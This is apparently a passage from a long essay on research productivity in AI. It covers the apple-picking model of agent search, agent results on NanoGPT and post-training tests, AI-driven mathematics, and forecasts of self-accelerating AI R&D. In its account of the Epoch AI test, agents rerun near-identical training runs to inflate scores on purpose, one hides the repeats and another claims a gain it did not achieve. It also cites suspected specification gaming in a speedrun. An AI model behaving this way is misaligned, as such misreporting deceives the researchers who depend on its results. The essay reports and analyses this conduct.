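A count of nouns is a poor measure of useful ideas in machine learning. It can miss new ideas described in old words, such as the Transformer's central mechanism, "attention", or the Chinchilla rule, which changed how developers used two quantities that already had names. A method that halves the cost of training counts for no more than a new dataset or fashionable jargon, even though the gains in efficiency came overwhelmingly from one change. Leading developers also keep many improvements secret, so those never appear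 in abstracts. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they used noun phrases and a different program for finding nouns, which suggests that their choice of software doesn't explain the pattern, but these checks can't show that the words correspond to anything useful.

The fitted ceilings are also less certain than the smooth curves make them look. Lu and colleagues estimated six parameters separately for each period, and the period from 2012 to 2017 contains only six yearly counts. A curve with six parameters can fit almost any six points. The raw counts may well have risen and fallen as described, but the estimates of the ceiling's height and the speed of the decline after AlexNet are based on very little data.

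The data for 2025 are also incomplete, because they come from a copy of the database made in December of that year. A noun counts as stable in 2024 only if ten papers also use it in 2025, so some nouns will look unstable only because the papers that use them had not been added yet. This would produce an apparent decline at the end of any dataset built this way. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period since 2022 is too short for a definite conclusion about large language models. Missing papers can't explain the decline after AlexNet, which ended long before 2025, but that decline was also the mildest.

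*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that computer science has narrowed, but with no sudden change. It measured how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers overlaps, using the full text of papers published from 2015 to 2025. Physics and mathematics stayed about as varied over that period. Computer science became less varied almost every year, at a nearly constant rate that slowed slightly after 2021. A gradual decline is harder to attribute to the Transformer than a sudden one, and the data can't show when the decline started because they begin in 2015.

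Bekkerman and colleagues also found that changes in journals' standard text can distort measures based on word counts. Journals added passages about licences and authors' contributions, which made topics in health and life sciences seem much less varied after 2022. Most of this decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases.

Even if the narrowing is real, it describes computer science as a whole. The Gini coefficient could rise because AI takes up more of the field, without AI researchers becoming any less varied. Lu and colleagues found that AI gained more new ideas and lost fewer old ones than other areas of computer science, and that its lead in new ideas grew with each breakthrough. Whether the losses in those other areas matter for AI depends on whether the successor to the Transformer will need ideas from them, which nobody yet knows.

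The steady gains in algorithmic efficiency are evidence against a simple version of the exhaustion story. If the field had used up its ideas after 2017, efficiency should have grown more slowly, and there is no good evidence that it did. Lu and colleagues can reply that a field may keep improving its current approach while losing the variety needed for the next one. Scale-dependent ideas make this reply more plausible, since growing budgets can keep measured efficiency rising even while researchers discover less. But the reply also means that steady progress can't count against their explanation. Only the arrival of a successor to the current approach, or a long wait for one, would be evidence either way, and they don't say how long the wait should be.

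Attention also probably does not use up variety the way mining uses up ore. Lu and colleagues compare the process with what happened in Tasmania, whose people lost bone tools, fishing and warm clothing after the sea cut them off from mainland Australia. That knowledge disappeared with the people who held it, whereas an abandoned research idea usually survives in print. Neural networks, for example, were a minority interest for decades before AlexNet. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis for structural biology, they found that the number of active ideas grew strongly after AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, although few new ideas appeared. They attribute the growth to AlphaFold reviving ideas that had gone nearly dormant. This suggests that neglected ideas can remain usable for a long time, although a field may still lose the people who know how to work with them.

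### An exhausted stock or a crowded corner

Discoveries could take more research either because few ideas are left or because too many researchers are working on the same small part of a large supply. If crowding is the cause, the researchers who stay in an area should become more productive when others leave, because fewer people are trying the same things, but if the ideas have run out, they should do no better than before. The migration into AI makes it possible to test this in the areas that lost researchers, provided that the test uses a measure such as the speed of an algorithm instead of a count of new words. The test would have to allow for the possibility that the best researchers left first.

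In another test, a funder could award grants at random to projects in popular and unpopular directions within AI and compare the compute saved per hour of research. Random awards matter because researchers tend to avoid directions they expect to fail, so low output from an unpopular direction may only mean that they were right to avoid it. If the unpopular projects did at least as well, the field would have plenty of ideas left, and researchers would be looking for them in too few places.

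The most direct test would be for researchers to take old published methods that hardly anyone uses, tune them as carefully as current ones, and compare the two at several levels of training compute. If an old method does better even in small training runs, people could have adopted it years ago but overlooked it, which would point to crowding. If it does better only in large runs, growing compute has made it worthwhile. If almost none of the old methods do better at any level, the known alternatives are probably poor, though there might still be good ideas that nobody has thought of.

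Chen and colleagues provide one such test. Both main ideas in their work were old, since researchers had tried growing a network during training by 2015 and running the same layers repeatedly by 2019. Earlier studies of growing networks tested them at only one or a few sizes, which may be why nobody noticed that the benefit increased with compute. The saving was already 1.55-fold at 10^20 calculations, an amount of compute that leading developers had passed years earlier, so this discovery seems to have required a proper test rather than a bigger computer.

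## What changes when AI systems do the searching

Retesting old methods carefully is slow and repetitive, and AI agents (models that plan, write code and run experiments by themselves) can do much of this work cheaply. But there may be improvements that a given agent would never find, however long it ran. If so, we can't treat agents simply as cheaper researchers and add them to research effort in the Jones law without changing the rest of the law.

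### The apple-picking model

Suppose an agent with $1,000 to spend improves a training program more than a human researcher would for the same money. Running the agent ten times might still give less than ten times the gain. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why by comparing the agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the higher branches, whereas a person can reach every apple. Once one robot has been round the tree, a second robot of the same height finds very little left to pick.

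In the model, the share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

share left = h × e^(−q_H·x_H − q_A·x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−q_H·x_H)

The reach, h, is the share of improvements that the agent can find. x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and q_H and q_A are how fast each searches per unit of spending. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for reach and r for the search rates.) The first term covers improvements within the agent's reach, which humans can find too. The second covers improvements that only humans can find. The exponentials mean that each extra unit of spending finds the same fraction of what is left.

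Suppose h is 0.6 and agents search ten times as fast per dollar as humans, so q_H is 1 and q_A is 10. Humans alone would then find 63% of the improvements with one unit of spending.

| Spending | Left within the agent's reach | Left beyond it | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.26 on agents | 4% | 40% | 44% |
| 0.52 on agents | 0.3% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.26 on agents, then 0.26 on humans | 3% | 31% | 34% |
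| 0.81 on humans | 27% | 18% | 44% |

Agents find 56% of all the improvements with the first 0.26 units spent on them, but only another 4% with the next 0.26. Humans would have found 10% with that second amount.

The best time to switch from agents to humans is when the next dollar buys equally much from either. After 0.26 units, 4.4% of the improvements are still within the agent's reach, and it finds them at ten times the human rate. Humans search more slowly but have the whole remaining 44% to look for, so the two are level. The general formula for the switching point is

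x_A = (1 ÷ q_A) × ln[h(q_A − q_H) ÷ ((1 − h)q_H)]

which here is 0.1 × ln 13.5, or 0.26. A developer with a smaller budget should spend all of it on agents. One with a larger budget should spend 0.26 on agents and the rest on people.

### Why progress would come in jumps

Suppose a new model with a reach of 0.8 comes out just after the old one has brought the total down to 44%. Half of the improvements that were out of reach become reachable, and spending 0.24 units on the new model brings the total down to 22%. Spending the same amount on the old model would have left it at 40%. Agents therefore make a burst of progress after each release and then run out of improvements they can reach.

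Between agent releases, humans find the same fraction of the remaining ideas per unit of spending as they did before agents existed. On a logarithmic chart, the share of ideas remaining falls in a straight line, drops suddenly when a new agent arrives, and then continues falling at its old slope.

Most models of AI-assisted research instead predict that better AI speeds up progress permanently. They assume either that AI makes human researchers more productive or that it can replace them, in which case cheaper computing adds to the workforce. These models also describe the state of knowledge with a single number, such as A in the Jones law, so it makes no difference who made the earlier discoveries.

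In the apple-picking model, it makes a large difference whether humans or agents did the earlier work. The table shows that spending either 0.26 units on agents or 0.81 units on humans brings the total down to 44%. A single-number model would treat these two situations as identical. But spending a further 0.26 units on an agent brings the total down to 20% if humans did the earlier work, and only to 40% if another agent did.

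Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to be smoother than this, because new models come out often and AI also helps human researchers. Their equation also leaves out how human inventions can replenish the supply of improvements that agents are able to find. The Muon optimizer, for example, came with new settings for an agent to tune. They also sketch a version in which agents' discoveries expand what the next generation can find, which matters for whether progress could sustain itself.

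The model also assumes that experiments are never the bottleneck. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents can find relatively few improvements to pretraining, because testing whether a change works at scale takes long, expensive runs. They expect agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a finished model, where changes are much cheaper to test.

### What agents have found on NanoGPT

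In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent run experiments on a small GPT-2-type model, each taking about five minutes on one chip. In about 700 trials over two days, the agent found about 20 changes, or one for every 35 trials, that together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%. Many of the changes adjusted numerical settings. Karpathy said that the gains were real and that he had not found them by hand, but he did not yet consider this groundbreaking research.

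By April 2026, four records in the NanoGPT speedrun credited an AI agent alongside a human. METR classified all four as shallow or moderate and none as deep, but found them much like recent human records picked at random. One of the agents, Station, also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody has published how many failed runs came before these successes or what they cost.

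METR's expenditure horizon, an attempt to measure such results properly, is the budget at which humans catch up with an agent that starts from the same point. In the example above, it is about 0.92 units, because that budget would let humans reduce the total to 40%, where the agent gets stuck. When agents are much faster than humans, the horizon is roughly ln[1 ÷ (1 − h)] ÷ q_H. A reach (h) of 0.8 gives 1.6 units, and a reach of 0.99 gives 4.6. If the agent can find everything, humans never catch up, so there is no horizon.

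In July 2026 METR reported on six models that each tried to improve the speedrun's 78th record, with up to $10,000 for a five-day run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of between $600 and $3,300. These are small contributions compared with all the human labour in the contest up to April 2026, which METR estimates at about $250,000. The best two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut the training time by about 1.5% and 1%.

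The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' work and judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to accept. The accepted ideas accounted for a smaller share of the gains, roughly 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly combinations of a few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". But the maintainer's favorite contribution came from GPT-5.5, which found from its training logs that data loading was slow and rewrote that part.

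The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% improvement by humans cost $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. The human figure also leaves out the cost of computing, while experiments made up about 70–90% of most agents' costs. METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips, which it thinks was wasteful, but it doubts that a less wasteful setup would have gotten the agents much further.

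It is less clear that the agents had hit a ceiling. METR describes their progress as L-shaped, with a quick drop in training time followed by a flat stretch, which fits the apple-picking model. But it also reports that each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars, increased the newer models' gains by roughly the same amount. If this pattern of diminishing returns without a ceiling continued, agents with a large enough budget would eventually find improvements that seem out of reach at $10,000.

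### Newer models, longer runs

A larger experiment somewhat supports the view that returns diminish gradually. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on another track of the speedrun, where the aim is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, had no internet access, and knew only that something better existed. The best human result was 2,600 steps.

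The best agent, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap. It closed about 41% in the first day and took nearly eight more days to close the same amount again. Progress slowed a great deal, but it did not stop, as it would have if the agent had run out of ideas it could reach.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. Opus 4.8 cut training time by 1.5% for METR and the number of steps by about 8% for Prime Intellect. GPT-5.5's results differed less, at about 1% for METR and 1.7% for Prime Intellect. The two experiments measured different things, but the starting points probably explain much of the difference. METR's agents began from the best program anyone had written at the time, while Prime Intellect's began well behind the human record, with more easy improvements to find.

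Some of those improvements may have come from memory. In earlier METR runs that started from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named some of them. Prime Intellect reports that none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method and that the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

It also found that nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, but the better models ran better experiments. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single noisy test, or mistook a bug in their own code for evidence that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each made the result worse on its own but improved it together.

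A model can think of an improvement but fail to recognize it because it can't tell a small gain from noise. The share of improvements within reach should therefore grow with the number of experiments an agent can run, as well as with each new model.

Newer models do seem better at finding new ideas. A LessWrong post, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, compares agents on a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas. The contest had not accepted Fable's record of 1.828 seconds when METR looked at it in August, and there were doubts about whether Fable had exploited loopholes in the rules.

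### Inventing a method

In these speedruns, an agent can make progress through hundreds of small adjustments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test meant to require a real invention. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method, and compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recently published human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method.

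GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore that its version slowed training. Sol's gain seems to have come from older methods it already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed a gain in its write-up.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one came out well by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. If people have to check every result an agent reports, using agents costs more than the computing alone. That lowers q_A in the apple-picking equation, because the checking comes out of the same budget.

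Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better but still fell short of the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 had the idea of using the same method from the start but gave up on it after several failed experiments.

This is only one method, though, and the comparison is unfair to the agents. The human method was chosen after it had already succeeded and been published, and nobody knows how many human teams spent 3,000 GPU-hours that year and found nothing. A fairer comparison would give people the same assignment and budget.

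Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made such a comparison in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of eight research problems. The model being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared the model with the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached their scores with less than half as much computing for experiments. Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one.

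Opus 5.5 is a newer model, which probably explains part of the gap between this result and Epoch AI's. But the budget was also much smaller, at no more than 40 hours on an H100 chip, and under the apple-picking model, agents should look best on small budgets. Opus 5.5 was also given the problems, so it didn't have to decide what was worth working on.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Agents' speed may have been improving much faster than the final scores they can achieve. But the difference between the two trends could also be purely arithmetical, because once scores flatten out, a small improvement in score produces a large improvement in efficiency. For example, if an expert's score rises from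 90 to 92 during the second half of the budget, a model that is always two points ahead reaches 92 at the halfway mark and so counts as twice as efficient.

Agents have also done well on some longer projects. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues) describes a system that spent several weeks post-training a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. It scored 0.86 in an Nvidia contest where the top human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. The system adjusted the mix of training data and the training recipe, so the result shows that agents can get strong results with known methods, but not necessarily that they can invent new ones.

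### Where discovery has sped up

If agents now find improvements easily, signs of this should appear in public records of discovery. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found the clearest signs in computer security. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August, and AI systems found at least 18 of those.

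These flaws look like low-hanging fruit in some respects. Of the 15 cURL flaws linked to AI, 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Worldwide, the number of reported flaws grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers were known to be exploiting grew by only 10%. Attackers can take months to exploit a new flaw, so the number of exploited flaws may still catch up.

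METR's records of algorithmic optimisation showed no such jump. Stockfish had accepted only one change that credited a language model, and that change made the engine 0.6% faster. METR calls the general pattern a puzzle, because AI developers have announced many individual successes.

One explanation, based on the apple-picking model, is that Stockfish may have few easy improvements left for an agent to find after years of large-scale testing. In security, by contrast, people had probably never examined most of the code carefully. METR suggests other explanations, such as that people are spending far more on AI searches for security flaws than for faster algorithms.

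AI companies may also be keeping their best discoveries secret. The ones they have announced are useful but modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's work had made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Anthropic limits how much the public version of Fable 5 will help with developing frontier language models. Public records could therefore understate what agents can do in this field in particular.

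### Mathematics

Until recently, mathematics seemed to fit the apple-picking model very well. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said AI was good at going through the long tail of open problems and "knocking off the easiest". He was talking about the hundreds of questions left by Paul Erdős, many of which had received little attention. By then, AI had helped solve about fifty of them, and about six hundred remained.

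Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air. In a mountain range, they would quickly reach the top of all the low walls but none of the high ones. He thought the next big improvement in the models might let them reach the top of a few more.

In August 2026 METR still had little evidence against this. It checked five well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped to solve that year. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when equations built from polynomials can be reversed. Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to it. METR called the evidence from these lists weak.

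By December, open problems in mathematics were being resolved much faster. In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and over 60 times the average yearly rate. The previous record for a single year was four.

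The most famous problems were among those solved. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

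Tao's description of AI as a solver of the easiest problems is therefore out of date. The hundred most-discussed problems are close to the opposite of a long tail, because mathematicians had thought about them most. He was right that progress would come in bursts as models improved, but he expected much smaller bursts. AI also does more than stumble on counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count doesn't address another of Tao's complaints, that AI tools either solve a problem or leave nothing behind that others can build on.

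Before this, many able people had worked on these problems for decades and solved less than one a year, which would have looked like strong evidence of depletion. That rate accurately described what human mathematicians could do, but anyone who had projected it forward would have been badly wrong.

The apple-picking model can explain all this by giving the newest agents a much greater reach, h, in mathematics. But it doesn't predict how much greater, and if h is set after seeing the results, the model can fit any result. It does predict that new solutions should slow down until there are better AI models. If the AI models that solved the first 32 problems keep solving others at the same pace, then either their reach is close to complete or the idea of a fixed reach is wrong.

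The recent results in mathematics are weak grounds for expecting the same burst in AI research. A computer can easily check a finished proof, but it cannot easily check whether a new pretraining method works. Companies also put unusual amounts of money and computing into famous problems, which partly explains the results. Still, the results show that a long record of slow human progress is a poor guide to how well a new kind of searcher will do.

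### Hard for whom?

In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, how hard an idea is to find depends on who is searching, unlike the depth of a seam of ore. They define a low-hanging improvement as one that the AI agent can find. In their equation, humans find high and low improvements at the same rate.

That is surely too extreme, because some ideas are hard for everyone. But the order of difficulty does differ in some cases. The setting that the NanoGPT code had been ignoring was easy to fix but apparently very hard for people to notice. Each of Karpathy's 700 trials was trivial, yet he had worked on the same program without finding the 20 that helped. People are impatient and their time is expensive, so some easy improvements are hard for them to find. Agents seem to have more trouble with ideas that take a long time to show any benefit.

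Finding an improvement also takes several abilities: thinking of it, getting it to work, and recognising that it has worked. Fable 5.1 knew the idea that Epoch AI was testing for but failed to get it to work. Many of the weaker models in Prime Intellect's experiment had the right ideas but failed to recognise them. Each of these steps could become easier without the others changing.

If difficulty depends on the searcher, then so does β. Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 0.48 for computer chess describes how quickly ideas got harder to find for human programmers using a particular testing system. It doesn't measure how much is left for a searcher with other strengths, which might find many ideas easily at first and use up the easy ones at a different rate. In the Jones law, this would appear as a sudden rise in δ, the constant that sets the overall pace, or in effective research effort.

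An experiment could test how much of the difficulty lies in the ideas and how much in the searcher. It would give a fresh agent the same budget on two equally fast versions of a program, one improved only by people and the other mostly by agents. The agent should gain about as much on both if the difficulty lies in the ideas, but much more on the version people improved if it lies in the searcher, as in the example where the agent cut the total to 20% in one case and 40% in the other. The experiment needs a program that no agent has worked on, and those are becoming scarce. METR's runs started from a NanoGPT record that already included work by Station and other agents.

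## What depletion implies for forecasts

Anyone who forecasts algorithmic progress is also forecasting research effort. On a path of steady growth, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so a forecaster needs to estimate both r and how quickly companies will add researchers, chips and AI agents. People often leave out the growth in effort, because they can extend a trend line for efficiency without mentioning it.

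### When effort keeps growing, and when it stops

Suppose r is 1, the value that Cunningham and colleagues use, and research effort keeps tripling every year. Efficiency then triples every year too, so after five years both have risen 243-fold. A company that started with 1,000 researchers would need 243,000, plus 243 times as many chips for experiments, unless AI systems made up the difference. Power, capital or politics may limit the growth in chips. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

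Now suppose effort stays at its present level, with λ and β both equal to 1. Constant effort then adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. Efficiency was growing at a continuous rate of ln 3, or 1.10, when effort stopped growing, so each year adds 1.10 times the starting level:

efficiency after five years = 1 + 5 × ln 3 ≈ 6.5

Efficiency rises 6.5-fold over five years instead of 243-fold. The gain is 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.2-fold in the fifth.

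An r of 1 is also compatible with heavier duplication and weaker depletion. Which combination of the two is assumed makes a large difference once research effort departs from its past trend. The table gives the rise in efficiency over five years, starting from threefold annual growth.

| Research effort | λ = β = 1 | λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 243-fold | 243-fold |
| Doubles every year | 50-fold | 70-fold |
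| Stays level | 6.5-fold | 14-fold |

When researchers duplicate much of each other's work, growth in their numbers contributes less to progress, so less is lost when that growth stops. The historical record for AI provides little evidence about which column is closer to the truth, because research effort has never stopped growing.

### Slower growth in compute

Slower growth in computing power would slow capabilities progress in two ways, because developers would have less compute both for training models and for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues calculated the combined effect, assuming that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research. If r is 1 and all compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency also grows fourfold, so effective compute grows 16-fold. If compute growth drops to twofold, efficiency growth also drops to twofold, and effective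 compute grows only fourfold. A forecaster who accounted for the slower compute growth but kept efficiency growth at fourfold would predict eightfold growth in effective compute.

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of effective compute. If METR's time horizon rises as a power of effective compute, its growth rate halves too. Whitfill and his co-authors applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI agents would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay is longer, at seven years, because agents would reach it later and more of the remaining progress would fall in the slow period.

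These dates already look too late. They extend a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months, but Tadepalli cites a METR estimate that it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a doubling time of about three months since 2024, which would bring tasks of several months within reach by mid-2028. The faster trend is also hard to reconcile with the model, in which horizon growth can speed up only if compute growth does. The speedup may be a one-time shift caused by training AI models to reason, or AI may have started to contribute to the research.

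The proportional rule also assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts quickly to a change in compute. In the Jones law, the gap between the actual growth rate and its new steady value halves in roughly 0.69 ÷ (λ × growth rate of effort) years. With λ at 1 and effort tripling every year, that takes between seven and eight months. If effort grew by only 20% a year, it would take almost four years. If effort growth slowed sharply, efficiency would therefore keep growing faster than the rule predicts for some time, because effort would still be high relative to depletion. Hiring could soften the slowdown further if progress depends on researchers as well as chips, though companies that buy fewer chips may also hire fewer people.

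### When AI systems supply the effort

The forecast changes more fundamentally if AI progress adds to research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with a fixed stock of chips that can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Its first two papers make it twice as efficient to run, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

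Suppose a workforce starts at one paper a month and doubles its output with each doubling in efficiency. If three successive doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the research needed for each doubling grows by more than a factor of two. In the Jones law, it grows by a factor of 2^β, so with no duplication the tipping point is β = 1, which is also r = 1.

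Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a 32-fold gain in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware combined. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Taken literally, the equation then gives infinite efficiency in a finite time, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits, but they see no reason for those limits to be just above the level of human researchers.

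Their case for an explosion rests on a best guess that r is between about 1 and 4. They argue that post-training and entirely new capabilities could each double the figure, since most estimates use training efficiency. This adjustment is right only if the measure of research effort already includes the people who produced those extra gains. A count of a company's whole staff probably includes them, but a count of authors in one subfield may not.

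How quickly progress would accelerate depends on λ and β separately. Chan and colleagues estimate that the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They use values averaged from Ho and Whitfill's estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the previous one. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as many discoveries, whereas duplicated work would make the increase less than twofold. With r unchanged, the tenfold increase takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5.

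This calculation leaves out the initial jump in research effort when AI researchers join human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer's chips could already support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. A jump that large would shorten all these times, but it would also make it less plausible to assume that researchers can work in parallel without limit.

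### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so doubling their efficiency doesn't double research effort. An r above 1 is therefore not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human researchers or chips.

The condition follows from the growth-rate form of the Jones law:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

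Suppose that raising efficiency by 1% leads to AI systems that raise total research effort by m%. The top of the fraction then rises by λ × m% and the bottom by β%. Growth speeds up if the top rises faster, so that λ × m is greater than β. Dividing by β gives

r × m > 1

If AI did all the research and efficiency translated directly into more AI researchers, m would be 1 and the condition would reduce to r > 1. Today m is less than 1. Cunningham and colleagues split it into the capability gained from better efficiency and the research effort gained from better capability, which they call the hardest part to measure.

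They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Past models suggest that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, acceleration requires a 4.5-point gain to double research effort, or about 15% per point with continuous compounding (closer to 17% if compounded point by point). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition for acceleration if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

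The actual figure seems to have been lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration over this period, but that it might do so soon.

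The 9% is probably too high as an average. Staff estimated their own productivity, and their estimates were for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. Experiments also don't speed up in proportion to staff productivity. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies total effort by about 1.6, or only 3% per point.

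But the recent figure could be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, it would be 17% per point, above the threshold. The threshold also falls as r rises. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, it is about 8%, so the same 9% would be enough. With an r of 0.5, it is 31%. The calibration therefore can't settle whether the loop is strong enough, but it does show what companies would have to measure.

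Spending gives a second way to estimate how much one point on the index raises total research effort. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more computing at run time implies that one point is equivalent to running 15–30% more AI agents. If agents account for a fifth of research spending, a point raises total effort by 3–6%. Even if the 30% figure is right, agents would have to account for at least half of spending for a point to raise effort by 15%. OpenAI's internal use of coding agents has grown very quickly, but no company publishes the share of its research spending that goes to agents.

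Even if the condition holds at first, it may not last. Suppose AI can improve only one of two stages that each use half of a training run's compute. Eliminating that stage would double efficiency, but progress would then stop unless AI could also improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts like this, because AI will probably help more with work that is easy to check.

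Money creates another feedback loop. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data that improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the one through algorithms, but it could still make total progress accelerate when the algorithmic loop is slightly too weak to do so alone.

### Capability and efficiency

The condition above treats AI's contribution to research as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough mediocre researchers could replace an outstanding one. He distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, as he uses the term, is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

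Capability gains and efficiency gains cannot replace each other. If AI could do half of all research tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold under his main assumptions, because people would still have to do the other half. If it could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. But capability gains without efficiency gains spread the same AI labour over more tasks, so total research labour never grows.

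Tadepalli therefore requires two returns to exceed 1. Each measures growth in one kind of improvement relative to growth in research effort. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so both conditions hold, though the second barely does. A 7% lower rate of efficiency progress would reverse the result.

The capability figure comes from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before, and he attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software. The 60% depends on how research hours divide between long and short tasks. He fitted that division using only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. Fitting all tasks longer than one hour would have lowered the 60% to about 30%. The capability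 return would still have been about 1.4, so this weakness alone doesn't overturn his conclusion that efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

Tadepalli varied the inputs across 200,000 simulations to see how much the uncertainty matters. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the input ranges, which he chose to span the published evidence.

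The rate of efficiency progress was by far the most important unknown. Learning it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. When the simulations are ranked by their rate of efficiency progress, acceleration occurred in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

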